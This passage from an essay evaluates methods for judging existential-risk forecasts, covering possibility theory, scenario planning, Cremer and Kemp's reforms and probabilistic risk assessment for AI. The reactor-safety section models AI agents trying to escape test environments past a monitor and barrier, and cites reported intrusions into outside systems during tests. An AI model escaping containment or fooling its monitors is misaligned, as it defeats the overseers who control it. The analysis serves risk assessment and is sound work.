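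An equally possible opposite effect therefore cancels the argument only if the benefit is urgent enough and nobody has better evidence. "AI might kill everyone" and "AI might prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone" cancel each other as bare possibilities, but not once someone has evidence that one is likelier. Hansson notes that when the benefit is exactly as urgent as the harm, the argument against the technology fails, but this is not an argument in its favour. The pistol argument still holds under this test because pulling the trigger for fun has no comparable benefit.

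The test of alternative causes is whether the harm could happen just as easily without the technology. Some people feared a "nano divide" between those with access to nanotechnology and those without. Hansson replies that any useful technology could create such a divide, including whichever one was funded instead. He applies the same test to hopes. The prospect of cheap desalination is a reason to fund research in general, but it favours nanotechnology only if someone can outline how nanotechnology would achieve it. By this test, a scenario in which an AI designs a plague must show what the AI adds to a skilled biologist's abilities. A scenario in which a machine escapes its makers' control passes more easily, because the escape could not happen without the machine.

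In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, a chapter for policy analysts, Betz (2016) calls arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because they compare only some of the possible effects and a fuller comparison will make them obsolete. That is true, but a quick test can still rule out bad arguments before anyone spends months on a fuller comparison.

### Shown to be possible, not ruled out, and ruled out

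The word "possible" covers very different states of knowledge. Gregor Betz, a German philosopher who has written mainly about climate prediction, calls a possibility *verified* if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, and *falsified* if someone has shown that what we know excludes it. Many possibilities have been described but neither verified nor falsified. Verifying a possibility in this sense does not mean showing that the event will happen. The climatologist Judith Curry applies the scheme to worst cases in a blog post, *What's the worst case?* (Curry, 2019), and gives verified possibilities a higher standing than unverified ones.

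According to Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, people face a dilemma when they try to identify the worst case without such distinctions. If they count only what somebody has verified, they will miss dangers that nobody has studied yet, but if they count everything that nobody has ruled out, the worst case gets worse the less they know. With the distinctions, however, a rule such as "prepare for the worst case" no longer gives a single answer, because somebody first has to decide whether it means the worst verified case or the worst one that anybody has imagined.

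Several existential risk scenarios fit the scheme easily. Physicists have all but falsified the claim that a fission bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and physics also rules out a finite machine with literally infinite intelligence. Self-copying diamond nanorobots are an intermediate case. A mirror bacterium belongs in two categories, because biologists have good reason to think it could live on mirror-image food but do not know whether it could survive in the wild.

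Joel Katzav, a philosopher of science, thinks we need a better account of what should count as possible. Under the standard definition, a claim is possible unless we recognise that our knowledge excludes it. Katzav objects that this confuses possibility with ignorance. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, he imagines a six-year-old who plays Minecraft on a computer with no internet connection. For all the child knows, a neighbour of the same age hacks into the game every night while the computer is switched off. The child's ignorance is no reason to take this seriously. But Katzav also finds Betz's definition too demanding, because it requires consistency with everything we know, and even the largest climate studies can test a prediction against only part of that.

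Katzav's alternative lies between the two. A claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that describes, at least approximately, how the relevant part of the world basically works. To meet this standard, an author must show that something like the present circumstances and known mechanisms could bring the event about. For example, in the 1970s and 1980s nobody could have refuted a specific figure for how long carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age, but the models were so crude that Katzav thinks nobody should have acted on such a figure. The possibility deserved to be taken seriously only when better climate models produced a delay.

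For AI, this standard is more useful than asking whether anyone can prove a scenario impossible. AI that speeds up AI research passes, because companies already have it. A superintelligence that builds diamond nanorobots within weeks does not pass yet, because it requires chemistry that nobody has made work. Failing the test doesn't rule that scenario out, and it might pass later.

Possibilities also combine differently from probabilities. In possibility theory, every claim gets a degree of possibility Π between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and

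Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

If an outcome has five routes, each with a possibility of 0.3, the outcome also has a possibility of 0.3. If the five figures were independent probabilities, the chance of the outcome would be 83%. Katzav likes the fact that extra routes do not raise the possibility. Climate models share many assumptions, so a result does not become more credible merely because many of them agree on it. Something similar applies to writers on existential risk who have read the same books. But analysts cannot multiply a degree of possibility by a number of deaths to work out how much prevention is worth, because that calculation requires a probability.

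### Plausible stories without probabilities

Business planners often leave out probabilities on purpose. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell began writing contrasting stories about the future of energy and asking managers how the company would cope with each. In the usual version of this method, called scenario planning, planners pick two important things they cannot predict, such as the price of oil and the strictness of regulation, and combine them into four stories. They check that each story is plausible, meaning that its steps are consistent with each other and with what people know. They avoid calling any story the most likely, because managers would then prepare for that one and ignore the rest.

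This works well when one plan can cope with every story, but less well when the stories call for opposite measures. If one story implies that a country should build advanced AI before its rivals, and another implies that everybody should stop building it, a government cannot choose between them without some idea of which is more likely.

Climate researchers have argued about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that politicians would then make up their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the experts had. Some of the scenarios' lead authors replied that there were good scientific reasons not to assign probabilities to events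 so far ahead, especially social and economic ones. Other researchers estimated probabilities anyway, with one group giving a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming between 1990 and 2100, and another giving 1.7 to 4.9°C. Leaving out the numbers does not stop people from using some, as Schneider said, but his opponents were right that a range for warming includes a guess about politics, however good the physics is.

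Granger Morgan and David Keith, who both worked on energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that adding detail to a story makes people overestimate how likely it is, as in the conjunction fallacy. They added that detail also makes it harder to think of other ways the world could reach the same outcome or a different one. People who have read four vivid stories may therefore think they have seen the whole range of possible futures.

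A set of detailed scenarios can leave out most of what might happen. Suppose each of four scenarios contains ten details, and each detail is 80% likely given the ones before it. Each scenario then has a probability of about 11%. Even if no two of them can happen together, the chance that one of the four happens is only about 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that none does.

Adding more scenarios does not help much if they all share the disputed assumption. *AI 2027* has two endings, but AI research speeds up dramatically before the story splits. A reader who compares the endings can learn something about how governments and companies might respond, but nothing about a world in which a chip shortage holds back progress.

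### Questions for authors

Bareis and colleagues end their review of AI scenarios with a checklist, which they offer to analysts, policymakers and academics. Its questions fall into five groups:

- Does the author measure progress by games and benchmarks, or treat human and machine abilities as the same thing?
- Does the scenario depend on consciousness or on a jump from today's AI to general intelligence, and what would prove that people had lost control?
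- Does the author expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances, and present the catastrophe as something that can be calculated?
- Does the argument deal with economics, materials, ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Do the author or the author's employer have something to gain from the attention?

The questions about growth and material conditions are the most useful, because a missing answer leaves a specific gap that someone can try to fill. The question about interests is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong. The checklist also doesn't define a good answer or specify how many bad answers a scenario can have and still count as a forecast.

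Bareis and colleagues distrust numbers more than a forecaster should. They argue that numerical estimates carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn authors into experts. One example they give is a paper in which, by their account, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Readers should ask where such a figure comes from, so a forecast should give the reasons for its number. But it still needs the number, because nobody can ever score a claim that AI "may well" destroy humanity.

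Cremer and Kemp direct their proposals at the field as a whole. They recommend four reforms:

- Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be and which futures are worth having.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They should adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster research.
- The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and ordinary citizens should judge its policy recommendations.

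Nobody can score a forecast until its author has said exactly which event it is about. Naming the event would also prevent some confusion. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction, although Ord's figure also includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential.

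Cremer and Kemp's third reform is for researchers to ask how much a hazard would raise the overall chance of extinction, given the world's existing weak points and how people would respond, rather than whether it could kill everyone. They write that a field that looks for one hazard to kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Their example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which does not seem like a global threat by itself. But if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been offsetting would arrive within a few years, on top of the first disaster.

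They admit that this kind of assessment is harder, but they expect it to be more accurate. It may not be, because each added interaction is another thing to estimate, and for AI there is little data on most of them. The method is most useful for finding weak points that can be fixed whatever the probabilities are, such as a power grid that nobody can run by hand if its software fails.

Cremer and Kemp also suggest a plausibility threshold to keep the field from spending time on "highly improbable or fictional events". Elsewhere in the paper, they follow Betz in defining "plausible" as consistent with background knowledge. Depending on how strictly someone applies it, such a threshold could let in almost anything that people know little about, or keep out claims that nobody has time to check completely. Katzav's standard would suit their purpose better.

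Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democracy. The first is accuracy. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which found that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people who think alike. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives this some support, since the median forecast beat the typical forecaster, though it did not beat extending the trend. The second is that humanity's future is a communal project, so the people affected should help to choose it. Researchers may know best how likely a danger is, but they have no special authority to decide which risks everyone else should take. Citizens' assemblies can make that choice, though they cannot settle technical questions by voting, such as whether nanorobots would overheat. The third is that democracy can act as a fail-safe against extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens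 would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

### Borrowing from reactor safety

Nuclear engineers could not estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting meltdowns, because there were hardly any. They developed probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from something that could go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and lists the safeguards that would all have to fail before it led to disaster. With two safeguards,

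yearly rate of disaster = rate of the starting event × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second fails | first has failed).

Suppose that AI agents in a laboratory try to leave their test environment ten times a year, that a monitor misses 5% of the attempts, and that an outer barrier fails 2% of the time. If these failures are independent, an agent will get out about once a century. But a trick that fools the monitor may also work on the barrier. If the barrier fails 20% of the time when the monitor has already failed, an agent will get out about once a decade. The estimate depends heavily on how often the barrier fails after the monitor has failed, which is the hardest of these probabilities to measure.

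The best-known early assessment of this kind, a 1975 study of American reactors, was better at identifying weak points than at calculating the total risk. Reviewers concluded three years later that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. But it had also identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

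Several groups have adapted the method to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) takes assessors through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting. The assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. In the same year SaferAI, a non-profit, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. This is an improvement on a single figure for the chance of existential catastrophe because critics can challenge each step separately.

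Reactor engineers had maintenance records for pumps and valves, but SaferAI had to ask experts to turn benchmark scores into chances of a successful attack, and it also used language models as simulated experts. Someone who sees only the final figure would not know this. Hansson warned in 2005 that risk analysis has little to offer when nobody can describe the technology, because its methods were made for well-defined dangers from familiar machines.

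His warning still applies to superintelligence, but much less to existing AI agents, because companies now have records of what those agents do. Anthropic's review found intrusions into outside systems in about one in 23,500 test runs. An engineer can use a rate like that, although it describes particular models in particular tests and may be a poor guide to their successors.

Precise models can hide guesses in other fields too. Katzav describes a study of sea-level rise that combined three estimates of the most the sea could rise by 2100: 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. The study weighted them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, to reflect how much experts disagreed about them, and produced a single exact-looking curve. Different weights would have given a different curve. The study was supposed to express possibilities without relying on probabilities, but Katzav points out that the middle of its curve came from an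 earlier probability estimate.

Modellers need some guesses to build a model, but they can mark them and show how the answer changes with each one, as Carlsmith did when he gave a wide range alongside his central estimate.

### Eight standards

These methods and the record of earlier scenarios suggest a short list of standards. The easiest checks come first, because a scenario that fails one may not need to be tested against the rest. Points marked "synthesis" come from no single author, and neither does the order of the list.

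1. State the use. The author says whether the scenario is a prediction, a demonstration that something is possible, an exploration of options or an attempt to persuade. (Synthesis.)
2. Name each technology and its evidence. The author says whether the technology exists, whether known mechanisms could produce it, or whether people have merely failed to rule it out. This scale adapts the distinctions that Betz and Katzav draw.
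3. Check the hard limits. The author calculates whether any step breaks a law of physics or requires an impossible computation. (Synthesis.)
4. Quantify the bottlenecks. Bareis and colleagues ask whether an author discusses material conditions at all. Asking how many chips, how much power and how many years a scenario needs is a synthesis.
5. Give conditional probabilities. As in a reactor assessment, the author estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The total should also allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong, using the formula of Ord and colleagues.
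6. Include rival scenarios. Scenario planners already write several stories. At least one of them should reject the assumption that people dispute most. (The last requirement is a synthesis.)
7. Name dated signs that would count against the scenario. The author says what people should see by a certain year if the scenario is wrong. (Synthesis.)
8. Invite hostile review. Cremer and Kemp ask for more varied researchers and for the judgement of citizens. Recruiting someone to try to refute the scenario before publication is a synthesis.

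An author who is only exploring an idea needs to say so and to admit which technologies are imaginary. Someone who warns that a disaster is possible should also have checked the hard limits. A forecast that a government will rely on should meet all eight standards.

These standards are for deciding how far to trust a forecast before the results come in. Meeting them does not guarantee that a forecast is true, and one that falls short can still turn out to be right. *What 2026 Looks Like* did not give a probability for each of its steps, yet most of its technical claims held up. But in 2021 nobody could have known that it would do better than the many other guesses about AI.

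### Grey goo, mirror life and self-improving AI

The table applies the list to three scenarios in the form in which their main advocates and critics have developed them.

| Standard | Grey goo | Mirror life | Rapid AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Warning about a possible accident | Case for not building mirror organisms | Prediction, in *AI 2027*, and similar work |
| Technology and evidence | Self-copying nanorobots; nobody has built one | Mirror molecules exist; mirror cells do not | AI that speeds up AI research exists |
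| Hard limits | Waste heat rules out the fastest versions of known designs | None known | Known limits are far above present machines |
| Bottlenecks | Calculated for sulphur, spread and heat, but not for developing the robots | Rough estimate of ten years or more; food in the wild uncertain | Modelled for chips and experiments, with conflicting results |
| Conditional probabilities | None | None in the 2024 warning | Some, with wide disagreement |
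| Rival scenarios | Fixed factories; slower or deliberate attacks | The organism starves, or immune systems recognise it | A growth spurt that ends; progress limited by chips |
| Dated signs | Only the goals of one research programme, which missed the first | Tests on mirror molecules could count against it, but have no dates | Many dated predictions, some already missed |
| Hostile review | Extensive | Two years of criticism so far | Extensive, but companies withhold data |

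Grey goo is still a thought experiment rather than a forecast, though its calculations are among the best for any such scenario. Freitas worked out how fast the self-replicating robots could spread if they existed, but neither he nor Drexler gave a probability that they would exist. The calculations are useful for finding out which versions of the danger are physically possible.

AI self-improvement comes closest to meeting the whole list, and critics can no longer treat it as a mere possibility. Its weakest point is that Erdil's and Kokotajlo's conditional probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by more than a factor of two. The forecasters could also choose better signs, since many of their dated predictions are about benchmark scores, which both sides expect to rise. A more useful sign would be how much each gain in AI capability adds to the productivity of AI research,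 because progress keeps accelerating itself only if this amount is above a certain threshold. Estimates of that threshold differ by about a factor of two, so a forecaster would have to choose a figure now and stick to it.

Good evidence for AI self-improvement does not show that the catastrophe that is supposed to follow will happen. A takeover scenario adds steps, such as getting money, helpers and laboratories, and each needs its own evidence. *AI 2027* gives much better support for its forecast of how fast AI will improve than for its account of how AI wipes people out in one of its endings.

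### When waiting for evidence is dangerous

A defender of speculation could object that governments following these standards would wait until it is too late. The objection is serious. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and researchers need ten years to gather good evidence about it. The chance of a disaster before they finish is about 18%. For some technologies, there might be no decisive evidence until a disaster happens.

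Mirror life shows why this is not an argument against the standards. The scientists who raised the alarm give no probabilities and no firm date, so they have not made a forecast. They don't need one, because they ask for little. Like the visitor with the pistol, researchers would give up almost nothing by stopping. They can go on making mirror molecules, which offer most of the expected benefits, and can reconsider if the danger turns out to be small. The evidence a government should demand therefore depends on what people would give up under the measure and how easily it can be undone.

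The other extreme includes universal surveillance and Bostrom's suggestion that governments might use force against a country that refused to regulate assemblers. Such measures would do great and perhaps permanent harm if the scenario behind them were wrong, and emergency powers may not even help in an emergency. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency provisions, even after allowing for severity. A government should insist on the full list before taking such measures.

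Many proposals for AI fall between these extremes. A pause in training large models would have serious drawbacks, including delaying some benefits that would have saved lives. But a government could make it temporary by writing the dated signs into the law, so that the pause would lapse after two years unless, for example, independent evaluators had found AI's contribution to AI research above the agreed threshold.
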